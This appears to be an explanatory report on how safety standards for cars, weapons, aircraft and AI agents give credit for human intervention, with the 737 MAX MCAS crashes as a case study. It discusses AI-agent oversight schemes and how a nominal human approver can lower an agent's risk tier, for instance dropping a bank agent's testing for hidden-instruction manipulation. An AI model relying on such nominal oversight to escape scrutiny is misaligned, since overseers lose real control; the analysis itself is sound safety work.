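A standard or law gives a risk class to a system or one of its functions, and that class determines how much analysis and testing the maker has to do. Engineers usually find the class by rating a few factors and looking up the combination in a table. For cars, weapons and AI agents, one of those factors is whether anyone could intervene. An optimistic rating of people's ability to intervene can therefore reduce the amount of testing required.

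### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

ISO 26262 is the international standard for faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, such as a steering motor that turns the wheels without a command. For each hazard that a fault could create, engineers rate three factors:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. E4 covers situations that make up more than about a tenth of driving time.
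- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and reflects whether the driver or others at risk could avoid the harm.

The combination gives an automotive safety integrity level. Level D requires the most rigorous development and level A the least. A hazard below level A needs only ordinary quality management. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, point out that the controllability rating lets engineers count the driver's ability to deal with a hazard as reducing the risk.

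Suppose a steering fault on a motorway has the highest ratings for severity (S3) and exposure (E4). Its level then depends entirely on controllability.

| Controllability | People who could avoid the harm | Implied probability of failure | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | 1% or less | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | 1% to 10% | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | More than 10% | D |

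Changing the judgement about drivers from C3 to C2 lowers the level by one letter. A major redesign of the car, so that people would probably survive the same fault, would lower it by the same amount.

The boundaries in the table match HSE's figures for plant operators. An operator who fails one time in ten is on the line between C2 and C3. One who fails one time in a hundred, the lowest failure rate HSE will accept, is on the line between C1 and C2. Drivers may do better than plant operators when a fault is obvious, because someone holding the wheel immediately feels the car pull to one side.

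An annex to ISO 26262 describes how to support a C2 rating with a test. If 20 drivers all avoid the harm, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 85% of drivers would. This is adequate under the annex, even though C2 nominally requires 90%. Supporting a C1 rating in the same way would take about 300 drivers without a failure, which may not be feasible, according to the annex. In practice, engineers often rate controllability without testing drivers. Monkhouse and colleagues describe hazard analysis as typically desk-based, with large spreadsheets and "energetic discussions about probable driver controllability".

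### When the driver is not driving

Monkhouse and colleagues trace the controllability rating to guidelines that a British industry group wrote in the 1990s, when engineers could assume that the driver was controlling the car and therefore knew what was happening around it. A driver who is reading while the car steers may respond to a fault much more slowly than an attentive driver, so a C1 rating that assumes attention could be wrong.

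Monkhouse and colleagues propose a revised model of how people and cars share control. It divides driving into strategy (such as choosing a route), manoeuvring (such as negotiating a junction) and control (such as steering and braking). For each task, the analyst records who does it, who monitors it and who could recognize a developing danger and act in time.

The method was tried on three driving features. With adaptive cruise control, the car slows itself down, but the driver has to help monitor this because another car may cut in and brake harder than the system is allowed to. With lane centring added, the car steers, the car and driver both monitor the steering, and the driver is responsible for safety. The third feature, a Level 3 system for traffic jams, performs and monitors most of the basic control tasks. The driver neither performs nor monitors these tasks but still shares responsibility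 for their safety. An ordinary controllability rating would hide this mismatch.

In the exercise, Monkhouse and colleagues also found that the list of driving tasks they used omitted deciding when to use the automation and monitoring it. Both tasks require the driver to know what the car can do. The researchers found that Audi was marketing traffic-jam features on two models, but only one model could follow a queue around a stranded vehicle. A driver who switched from that model to the other could easily expect too much of it.

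The revised model helps analysts find hazards but doesn't produce a new controllability rating. Monkhouse and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs a method to go with it.

*Controllability and Driving Automation* (Shah and Ibarra, 2025) discusses ratings that are too strict. Suppose engineers give a headlamp failure the highest ratings for severity and exposure, but rate its controllability C1 because a driver can slow down and stop. The headlamp controller then needs level B. If a manufacturer puts the same controller in a car with no driver, nobody can respond, so the rating becomes C3 and the controller needs level D, even though it hasn't changed and plays no part in the automation. Shah and Ibarra argue that such jumps raise development costs and make parts harder to reuse. Under the present rules, an analyst must either assume that nobody can control the hazard or depart from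 the standard by using another method.

They have a point about cost, but a stricter level may still be justified. If drivers were preventing 99% of the harm from headlamp failures, removing them removes a valuable safeguard. The driving software might replace it by detecting the failure and stopping the car, but the manufacturer should have to show that the software responds in time and doesn't depend on the failed part. The controllability rating may also need to give some credit for people outside the car, because it covers anyone at risk who could avoid the harm.

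Shah and Ibarra want a new definition of controllability that works with or without a driver. They add that it must preserve the principles of the old one, so that the change doesn't introduce new risks.

### Software control in weapons

The US military's main safety standard is MIL-STD-882E, published as the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). It treats software differently from hardware because engineers can seldom estimate from past data how often a particular software function will fail. For software, they combine the severity of the possible accident with the amount of control the software has, rather than with a probability.

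There are five categories of software control. The examples below are for an invented missile launcher.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The software controls hazardous equipment, with no possibility of safe detection and intervention | It can fire a missile and nothing can stop it |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Independent safety mechanisms have time to step in, or an operator must act immediately on what the software displays | It can fire a missile unless a separate device blocks the launch |
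| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Someone or something else must complete the command, and there are several independent backups | It prepares a launch, but an operator must turn a key and separate locks must open |
| 4. Influential | The software informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | It displays the temperature of a store that has its own cooling |
| 5. No safety impact | The software neither controls hazardous equipment nor provides safety information | It prints the crew's rota |

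The engineers then look up the category and severity in a matrix. Catastrophic accidents include any that kill someone or cause a loss of at least $10 million. Critical accidents include those that cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. Marginal accidents make someone miss at least a day of work, and negligible ones do not.

| Category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
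|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The number in the matrix sets the level of rigour, meaning the minimum analysis and testing:

- At 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing.
- At 2, they can leave out the analysis of the code.
- At 3, they can also leave out the analysis of the design.
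- At 4, they only have to carry out safety testing.
- At 5, they need no safety analysis or testing.

If an accident could kill someone, software in category 2 requires the same full analysis as software in category 1. Designers can reduce the analysis only by reaching category 3, which requires redundant backups as well as someone or something to complete the command. A lone operator who can intervene therefore doesn't reduce the required analysis when a death is possible. In ISO 26262, by contrast, a C2 rating lowers the level for a potentially fatal fault from D to C. Engineers who follow both standards, as *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes for military systems, can't convert one set of levels directly into the other.

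Category 2 requires less work than category 1 only if the worst outcome is critical, in which case the programme can skip the analysis of the code. For marginal and negligible accidents, the two categories require the same work. Category 2 covers software that displays a warning on which an operator must act, and its definition assumes that the time available "does not exceed" the time the operator needs. Taken literally, this describes an operator who has just enough time or too little. The drafters probably meant the opposite, but an assessor should compare the two times instead of relying on the category's name.

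The matrix also affects what happens if a programme skips the required work. At level 1, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as "high", and its manager must decide whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. At level 2, the programme records the contribution as only "serious". A more favourable view of the operator can therefore reduce both the amount of testing required and the level of risk recorded if that testing is skipped.

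### Smith's fault-tree check

Engineers can disagree about whether software belongs in category 1 or category 2. In *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, Smith (2018) suggests checking the choice with a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine to cause an accident (the "top event"). The engineer multiplies the failure probabilities of independent safeguards, as in layer of protection analysis.

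Smith assumes that the software always fails, so only the operator and the hardware can provide protection. He assumes that an operator fails one time in 1,000 and a hardware safeguard one time in 10,000.

| What could stop the accident | Calculation | Probability of the top event |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| One operator | 1 × 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Two hardware safeguards | 1 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 | 1 in 100 million |
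| Three hardware safeguards | 1 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 | 1 in a trillion |

A top event with a probability of 1 suggests category 1, because nothing would stop the software from causing the accident. Smith takes a probability of 0.001 as a sign of category 2, and he thinks engineers need further analysis to decide the category for probabilities in between.

The check shows what a design depends on. With one operator and software that always fails, the probability of an accident is the operator's probability of failure. But Smith assumed that probability instead of measuring it, and his figure is a tenth of the lowest HSE will accept for an operator answering an alarm. With HSE's typical figure, the probability of an accident is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If the operator missed dangerous actions as often as the testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt study, it would be 0.864. The design is the same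 in both cases, but neither result confirms category 2.

The check also separates categories 2 and 3 poorly. Smith's examples include a design from each category with two hardware safeguards, and the result for both is one in 100 million. His category 3 calculation leaves out the operator who has to complete the command, so it can't show whether that operator reduces the risk.

Smith also tried the method on a more detailed tree for a fictitious launching system. Assuming that the software and firmware always fail, he found that the probability of an accidental launch was about one in a million. He put the software in category 2 and recommended further checks, including a review by the system safety team. This is a sensible use of the method as long as someone on the team questions the operator's figure.

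### The missing successor

MIL-STD-882E is 14 years old, but no MIL-STD-882F seems to have appeared, and a notice from the Department of the Air Force (2026), dated 1 May, still refers to MIL-STD-882E. The Air Force, which maintains the standard, issued an amendment in September 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) says the amendment mainly added requirements about harm to civilians, and lists no changes to the software tables.

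A working group has been considering whether to revise or replace MIL-STD-882E. It identified 31 possible replacements from outside government. Only one seemed viable, and the group rejected it partly because it gave too little guidance on analysing hazards that involve hardware, software and people. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the group's technical experts had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. A new version would need the group's recommendation and approval from the Pentagon's standards council.

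### Two scores for AI agents

AI agents have no established equivalent of these standards, but researchers have begun to propose scoring schemes. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, start from a formula much like the basic risk calculation:

**expected loss per decision = probability of a failure × probability that the failure causes harm × average loss when it does**

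The middle term depends on the level of automation, which is the highest of three scores between 0 and 1. The decision authority score is 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves and 1 if the system decides. The lack of override score is higher when people are less able to override the system, and the slow detection score is higher when people take longer to notice a failure.

Srivastava and Sah use the highest score because any one of these weaknesses can lead to harm. Suppose a person approves every action (0.5) and can easily override the system (0.1), but failures go unnoticed for weeks (0.9). The average is 0.5, which looks moderate. The highest score, 0.9, reflects the risk correctly because the override is of little use when nobody knows it is needed.

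The paper also proves that, if executing a bad output always causes harm, the middle term equals the share of bad outputs that the system executes. This is the most useful part of the framework because an organisation can measure that share by planting errors and counting how many the system executes, rather than estimating an abstract probability.

Their worked examples use assumed figures instead. In one, a lender makes 1,000 decisions a month, of which 3% involve a failure, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With little human oversight, 85% of failures cause harm, and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% cause harm, and the expected loss falls to $225,000. The reviewers cost $100,000, so the lender saves $950,000 a month overall.

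Those savings assume that reviewers catch 85% of failures. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the lender would lose $1,296,000 a month, slightly more than under the supposedly high-automation arrangement, and would still have to pay the reviewers. At the 60% catch rate from the permission-policy experiment, the loss would be $600,000. Neither experiment involved loans, but the comparison shows how much the lender's loss depends on the assumed catch rate.

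The other example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after new software reactivated old code. Srivastava and Sah put its automation level at 0.9. They assume that stronger oversight would have lowered the level to 0.3 and that 15% of failures would then cause harm. But in the lending example, they pair the same 15% with a level of 0.1. The framework has no established way to convert a level into a probability. They also infer from the size of this one loss that the software had a 98% chance of failing, although a single event can't show how often such failures occur.

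The TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC), by Liu and colleagues, sorts agents into tiers without estimating a loss. The assessor scores an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on 12 dimensions, including its autonomy, its authority to act, the sensitivity of its data and whether people can reverse its actions. Any score of 3 puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest, as does autonomy level 5 on the scale by Feng and colleagues, where the user only observes. An agent whose highest score is 2 goes in Tier 2, and one that scores 1 on every dimension normally goes in Tier 1.

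ARC also has a rule about average scores, but it never changes the tier, because the average can reach the threshold of 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores 2 or more, and that already puts the agent in Tier 2 or above. Like the framework by Srivastava and Sah, ARC in effect uses the highest score.

The tier determines the recommended safeguards. Tier 1 calls for documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 can require outside validation, reports to regulators and approval by the company's board.

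### One agent scored both ways

The online shop's refund agent pays refunds of up to £200 by itself and asks a manager to approve larger ones. Suppose the shop responds to a poor risk assessment by requiring the manager's approval for every refund. The manager gets no extra time and soon begins to click "approve" without reading the requests.

| | Present rule | Manager approves every refund |
|---|---|---|
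| Decision authority | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lack of override | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Slow detection | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Automation level | 1 | 0.9 |
| ARC score for autonomy | 2 | 1 |
| ARC score for authority to act | 3 | 3 |
| ARC tier | 3 | 3 |

Lack of override gets 0.6 because the manager can pause the agent only during working hours, and slow detection gets 0.9 because the shop learns about most wrong refunds from customer complaints. These two scores are judgements, since Srivastava and Sah provide no scale for converting hours into scores. Authority to act scores 3 because ARC's definition gives that score to agents with full authority to execute transactions.

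The new rule has little effect on either scheme's result. The automation level falls only from 1 to 0.9 because detection is still slow, and the ARC tier stays the same because the agent can still pay out money. But a less careful assessor could get very different results. If the shop argued that the manager would spot and veto every wrong refund immediately, the scores for lack of override and slow detection might both fall to 0.1. The automation level would then be 0.5, even though nobody is reading the requests.

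ARC can also produce different results for similar agents. Liu and colleagues give an illustrative transaction agent, a type they describe as executing payments and purchases, only 1 for authority to act. That is the score for agents that read information or give advice, and the agent ends up in Tier 2. By ARC's own definitions, an agent that can complete payments should score 3 and be in Tier 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that users may reach different results.

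Neither scheme has evidence to support its weights. Srivastava and Sah leave testing to future work and estimate that a convincing study would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them involving systems with low automation. Liu and colleagues drew their 12 dimensions from existing guidance on AI governance. Their scores are illustrative, and the researchers have not shown that Tier 3 agents cause more harm than Tier 2 agents.

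Using the highest score also has the drawback of placing many agents in the top tier. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score, four are in Tier 3 and none is in Tier 1. Even a coding tool that only suggests text for a programmer to accept is in Tier 2. An organisation with hundreds of agents might find most of them in the top tier, with little guidance about which to examine first. Liu and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that several safe features shouldn't cancel out one dangerous one. That is a good reason to look closely at an agent, but it doesn't show that every agent in the tier needs the same safeguards.

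### What counts as proof that a person can intervene

The standards and scoring schemes differ most in the evidence they require about the human.

| Scheme | What supports credit for a human | Measured failure rate required? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A judgement, or a test, that enough drivers or others at risk could avoid the harm | No, but the ratings correspond to success rates |
| MIL-STD-882E | A design that allows detection and intervention, or that needs someone to complete a command | No |
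| Smith's fault trees | An assumed operator error rate of one in 1,000 | No |
| Srivastava and Sah | Approval rights, the ability to override and the speed of detection | No, but their theorem identifies what to measure |
| TrustX ARC | A description of how people supervise the agent | No |

ISO 26262 comes closest to crediting actual performance because its ratings correspond to the share of people who succeed. But its suggested test is small, and people who know they are in a driving test may be more alert than someone whose car has been driving itself for an hour.

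MIL-STD-882E is stronger on independence. A safety mechanism that shares a sensor with the software wouldn't meet the definition of category 2, so applying the standard could reveal a mistake like the shared gauge at Buncefield. But an operator can still miss the warning, even with an independent display and enough time.

ARC depends on the supervision arrangement, much as the IMDRF matrix for medical software depends on what doctors are supposed to do with the output. An agent scores 1 for autonomy if a human must be in the loop for every action, even if that person doesn't read the requests. HSE's rules for chemical plants are much more demanding, because a company must document that its operator can detect the problem, diagnose it and respond in time.

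### The incentive to add a nominal human

A nominal human is someone who appears in the design as a safeguard but rarely prevents harm. Adding one can be cheaper than analysing the software. Smith recommends that engineers who want a lower control category consider adding hardware controls or "operator verification", and notes that the lower category may save money on demanding work such as code analysis.

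This can be a reasonable trade if the operator is effective. Suppose a system would have one demand a year after full analysis and three after reduced analysis. With reduced analysis and an operator who misses one demand in ten, the system would cause 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 harmful events a year, compared with one a year with full analysis and no operator. If the operator misses 86.4% of demands, it would cause about 2.6. The trade makes the system safer only if the operator misses fewer than one demand in three.

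A third scheme from 2026 shows how large the reward for a label can be. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for AI agents in banks:

**risk score = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool score**

Impact scores range from 1 to 10. Autonomy scores range from 1 to 5, where 1 means that a person approves every action. The tool score is higher for agents with more tools or more dangerous ones, up to 20. An overall score of at least 28.5 puts an agent in the top tier, and a score below 15.2 puts it in the lowest.

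One of the simulated agents executes trades for a bank. It scores 10 for impact, 5 for autonomy and 13 for tools, so its risk score is 0.6 × 10 × 5 + 0.4 × 13 = 35.2. If the bank adds someone who approves every trade, the autonomy score drops to 1 and the risk score to 0.6 × 10 × 1 + 0.4 × 13 = 11.2. This moves the agent from the top tier to the lowest. The bank then only has to check the distribution of the agent's outputs, and no longer has to test whether hidden instructions can manipulate the agent or how it handles extreme inputs to its tools.

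Any agent with an autonomy score of 1 falls in the lowest tier, because even with the highest possible impact and tool scores, its risk score is only 0.6 × 10 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. Narayanan and Nagaraj took care to prevent the number of tools from distorting the tier, but a bank can still change the tier by changing how it describes its human oversight. They require a chief risk officer or delegate to countersign the impact score, but describe no similar check for the autonomy score.

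### Guarding against nominal oversight

One defence is to give no credit for a human when the possible harm is very severe. MIL-STD-882E does this by requiring the same work for categories 1 and 2 if someone could die. It also discourages programmes from relying only on training and procedures to control catastrophic or critical hazards. The European Commission similarly does not let makers leave the high-risk class just by adding human involvement. These rules are hard to exploit, but they give companies less reason to invest in operators who would actually prevent accidents. They can also create the kind of expense that Shah and Ibarra criticize.

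Another approach is to assume that the human fails until someone provides evidence otherwise. A Pentagon handbook that Smith quotes already has this rule for software errors, which engineers should give a probability of 1 in a fault tree unless analysis supports a lower figure. Applying the same rule to operators would have changed Smith's example. The software and the operator would both be assumed to fail, giving the top event a probability of 1, which points to category 1. The programme could then justify a lower category by testing operators in realistic conditions.

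Assessors can do a quick version of this check under any scheme by working out the risk class with and without the human. If the class changes, the system's rating depends on the human, who is serving as a safety device. The organisation should then have to test that person's performance as it would test a device's.

The evidence also needs to stay current. Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. But none of these changes when the manager gradually stops reading refund requests. Regularly planting errors would reveal the problem, and the organisation could move the agent to a higher tier if the manager caught too few of them.

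Makers usually need a risk class early in development, before they have a finished system to test operators on. They could start with the class that assumes no human intervention, but they would have to do all the analysis that the operator was supposed to make unnecessary. Or they could use a provisional figure for operator performance from a similar system and test it before release. If the operators then performed worse than expected, the makers would have to do the analysis they had skipped, when design changes are most expensive and the pressure to accept the original figure is greatest.

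## The 737 MAX: a risk class based on an assumed pilot response

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly and immediately if one of the 737 MAX's flight-control functions malfunctioned, and it chose the function's risk class on that basis. A faulty sensor triggered the function on three known flights. One crew landed safely, but the other two flights crashed, killing 189 people off Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019.

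### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor. Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the wings were already meeting the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). Its fix included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original design of MCAS, which acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. A high reading from either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could trigger MCAS, so one faulty sensor was enough. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.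 Two cutout switches would stop MCAS, but they also disconnected the electric trim, so the pilots then had to adjust the stabilizer by hand.

### Aviation's hazard classes

Aircraft makers classify each possible failure by its effect, and the class limits how often the failure may happen. The limits below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

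| Class | Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
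| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

A fleet that flies a million hours a year could therefore have ten major failures of a given kind every year, but only one catastrophic failure in 1,000 years. Designers must also ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure. Hazardous and catastrophic failures normally require a detailed safety analysis, while a good service record on similar aircraft may be enough for a major one.

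Boeing worked under older guidance but used the same four class names. It rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a design in which a single sensor could trigger MCAS.

### The assumptions behind "major"

Boeing told the NTSB that it relied on assumptions about pilots that it used for all its models and that were based on FAA guidance:

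- Pilots would readily recognize the unintended movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls.
- They could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, for example by trimming.
- If the movement continued, they would recognize a "runaway stabilizer" and follow the procedure for it, which includes using the cutout switches.

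Boeing did use a simulator to test how pilots responded. Its engineers moved the simulated stabilizer as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the controls get heavier. But the engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots got none of the other alerts it would cause. Boeing said it was evaluating the response to the movement, whatever the cause. Isolating one effect is normal in an experiment, but here the cause determined what else pilots would have to deal with.

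In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve handling at low speeds. Pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator, and the risk class stayed the same. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). In a letter included in the report, the team's chair describes how MCAS evolved from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive" and asks whether poor communication was one reason the consequences were not addressed.

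The "major" rating depended on pilots responding correctly almost every time. Suppose that MCAS malfunctions as often as the class allows, and that the aircraft crashes whenever the crew fails to respond properly. To keep crashes within the catastrophic limit, crews could fail no more than once in 10,000 malfunctions (one in a billion divided by one in 100,000). That is a hundredth of the lowest failure rate that HSE will accept for a plant operator. Airline pilots practise emergencies more than most operators do, so they may well be more reliable, but a hundredfold difference needs evidence.

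Aviation's method did not require Boeing to provide a probability of crew failure. Three flights are too few to estimate that probability, and other crews may have handled malfunctions that remain unknown. But if crews failed in one of every 10,000 malfunctions, two crashes would be expected only after about 20,000 malfunctions.

### What the three crews did

The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one on the two Lion Air flights and 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. According to the NTSB, none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

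The first crew, who flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before the crash, countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the cutout switches to cutout, returned them to normal, saw the problem return and set them to cutout again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

The next crew to fly the aircraft did not identify the problem. They trimmed against MCAS, and it acted again about five seconds later. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS. After they retracted the flaps, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but not fully towards the end.

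The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. By then the stabilizer was already forcing the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, they briefly used the electric trim, which suggests that they had turned the switches back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later. The pilots had stopped MCAS for a time but had not reached a safe state, which is the last stage of an override.

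### Four separate errors

The assumed response was wrong about time, recognition, simultaneous alerts and repeated activation. These errors need different remedies.

FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait at least one second before reacting to certain malfunctions, to represent the time needed to recognize the problem, and then another one to three seconds. Manufacturers seem to have turned this into an assumption that airline pilots will respond correctly within four seconds, according to the General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023). The report draws on the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which found no studies to support these times. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took much longer than the guidance suggests, even when they expected the event.

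The Ethiopian captain first used the trim switches about 12 seconds after MCAS began to move the stabilizer, though he may have been pulling on the control column before that. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a test scenario in which a Boeing test pilot found a response slower than ten seconds "catastrophic". The same malfunction could therefore be classed as "major" or "catastrophic", depending on whether the pilot responds a few seconds sooner or later.

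Boeing expected pilots to recognize a runaway stabilizer by its continuous movement. But the movement MCAS caused was not continuous, because MCAS stopped when pilots used the trim switches and later started again. Pilots were also unlikely to suspect MCAS, since most of them had never heard of it. The House Committee criticizes Boeing for not telling pilots about MCAS and for rejecting an indicator light for it.

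**Simultaneous alerts.** The faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. Each alert pointed to a different problem, and the first Lion Air crew worked through three checklists, only one of which covered a runaway stabilizer. With so many alerts from one fault, it was hard to tell which mattered most. As at Buncefield, where the stuck gauge kept the alarms silent, the fault that made human intervention necessary also made it less reliable.

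**Repeated activation.** Trimming correctly against MCAS stopped it for only five seconds, but Boeing's assessment treated the response as something pilots would do once. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, pilots had to respond about once every 18 seconds for six minutes. A crew with a 99% chance of fully countering each movement would still have an 18% chance of falling short at least once in 20 movements, though one lapse might not be fatal.

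More time to respond would not have given the pilots any information about what was wrong. A dedicated warning might have, but it would not have stopped MCAS from activating again, whereas a limit of one activation would have. Comparing the two sensors could have prevented the need to counter MCAS at all, because the sensors disagreed widely on all three flights.

### Crew actions, training and maintenance

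According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the crash in their final report, and treated Boeing as the catalyst for events that would not have ended in disaster without the other factors. The Los Angeles Times (2019) summarized the causes as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. The investigators also identified pilot errors, according to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019).

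Maintenance staff could have stopped the second Lion Air flight from taking off with the fault. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) explains that someone had installed a faulty sensor before the first flight, and that the entry describing the defects after that flight was incomplete. Nobody fixed the fault, although the first captain told an engineer about three alerts. The NTSB's list of those alerts does not include the stick shaker or the automatic nose-down movements. Without that information, the first crew's recovery did little to protect the next crew.

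After the Lion Air crash, regulators ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with unintended stabilizer movement but did not require formal training. The role of the Ethiopian crew is more disputed. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes March 2022 comments to the Ethiopian investigators, in which the NTSB argued that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have allowed the pilots to recover.

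That may be true, and the first Lion Air crew did recover. Their recovery shows that an override was possible, but not how often an ordinary crew would succeed. The NTSB's earlier report also says that designers should limit the consequences of human error. Better crew performance might have saved the Ethiopian flight, but Boeing was wrong to assume that crews would reliably perform that well.

### What has changed

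The NTSB (2019) made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and the FAA to develop "robust tools and methods" for checking assumptions about pilots.

The FAA's 2024 guidance replaced a version from 1988. Before counting on a crew's response, a manufacturer should now verify that the aircraft will provide the necessary indications, that pilots will recognize them, and that pilots can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. It should also consider what happens if the pilots respond late or not at all. If the crew cannot do what is necessary, the manufacturer should change the task or the system. The FAA adds that crew action should not replace appropriate system design.

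This would probably have exposed the problem with MCAS, because an assessor would have had to consider a pilot who did nothing for ten seconds. But the guidance is voluntary, and manufacturers can propose other ways to comply with the underlying rules. They can still treat a response as successful if the indications are recognizable and the workload is not excessive. The FAA says that calculating probabilities of crew error is "not currently considered feasible", so an assessment counts on a response either completely or not at all. Car makers, by contrast, have to decide whether 90% or 99% of drivers could control a fault.

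Congress went further in 2020 with a law, quoted by GAMA, that bars the FAA from certifying a new airliner unless the manufacturer has used realistic pilot response times, based on test data, analysis or another technical method. This requirement begins only after the FAA issues regulations that follow from an expert review. The FAA has completed a preliminary review of pilot response assumptions, according to testimony published by the US Department of Transportation.

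Manufacturers have been writing their own guidance through GAMA. In 2023, GAMA recommended a method for measuring realistic response times with representative pilots, including the effect of surprise. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes a method for identifying pilots' likely mistakes during design. Its *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) covers how to choose pilots who resemble those who will fly the aircraft. This addresses a weakness of relying on test pilots, who may be more skilled than the average airline crew and more prepared for a fault.

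Manufacturers still have no standard pilot response time that they can safely use. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) reviewed the research for the FAA in *Human Factors Information and Processes* and found that more specific results, such as the number of seconds pilots take to respond in a given situation, apply less to other situations. They list the assessment of manufacturers' assumptions about response times and error rates as a research gap.

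Better simulator tests can fill only part of that gap. A particular fault can surprise a pilot only once, so each realistic trial needs a new crew. Testing a few dozen crews could reveal that an assumption is badly wrong. But a manufacturer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that crews fail less than one time in 10,000.

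## Matching safeguards to the risk

Comparing the aircraft's two sensors could have stopped a faulty one from triggering MCAS, but testing more crews would not have. Safety engineers generally look for design changes like this before they rely on a person to intervene.

### The order of safeguards

Engineers usually choose safeguards in this order:

1. Remove the hazard.
2. Limit what the system can reach or do.
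3. Add automatic protection.
4. Rely on a person, but only where that person can succeed.

The US military's MIL-STD-882E ranks safeguards in a similar order. It puts designing out the hazard first and procedures and training last, just below warning devices.

Human intervention comes last because the other safeguards work even when nobody has noticed a problem. On its busiest night, the online shop's refund agent could lose the shop £60,000 before anyone checked. The shop could respond at each step.

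| Step | What the shop changes |
|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | The agent loses its access to customers' bank details |
| Limit its reach | The agent can pay out no more than £5,000 a night |
| Add automatic protection | A separate program rejects a second refund for the same order |
| Rely on a person | The manager reads refunds above £200, with the order history alongside |

The nightly limit alone cuts the largest possible loss from £60,000 to £5,000. A manager would have to stop 11 of every 12 wrong refunds to do as well. However, once the agent reaches the limit, customers who are owed money have to wait until morning.

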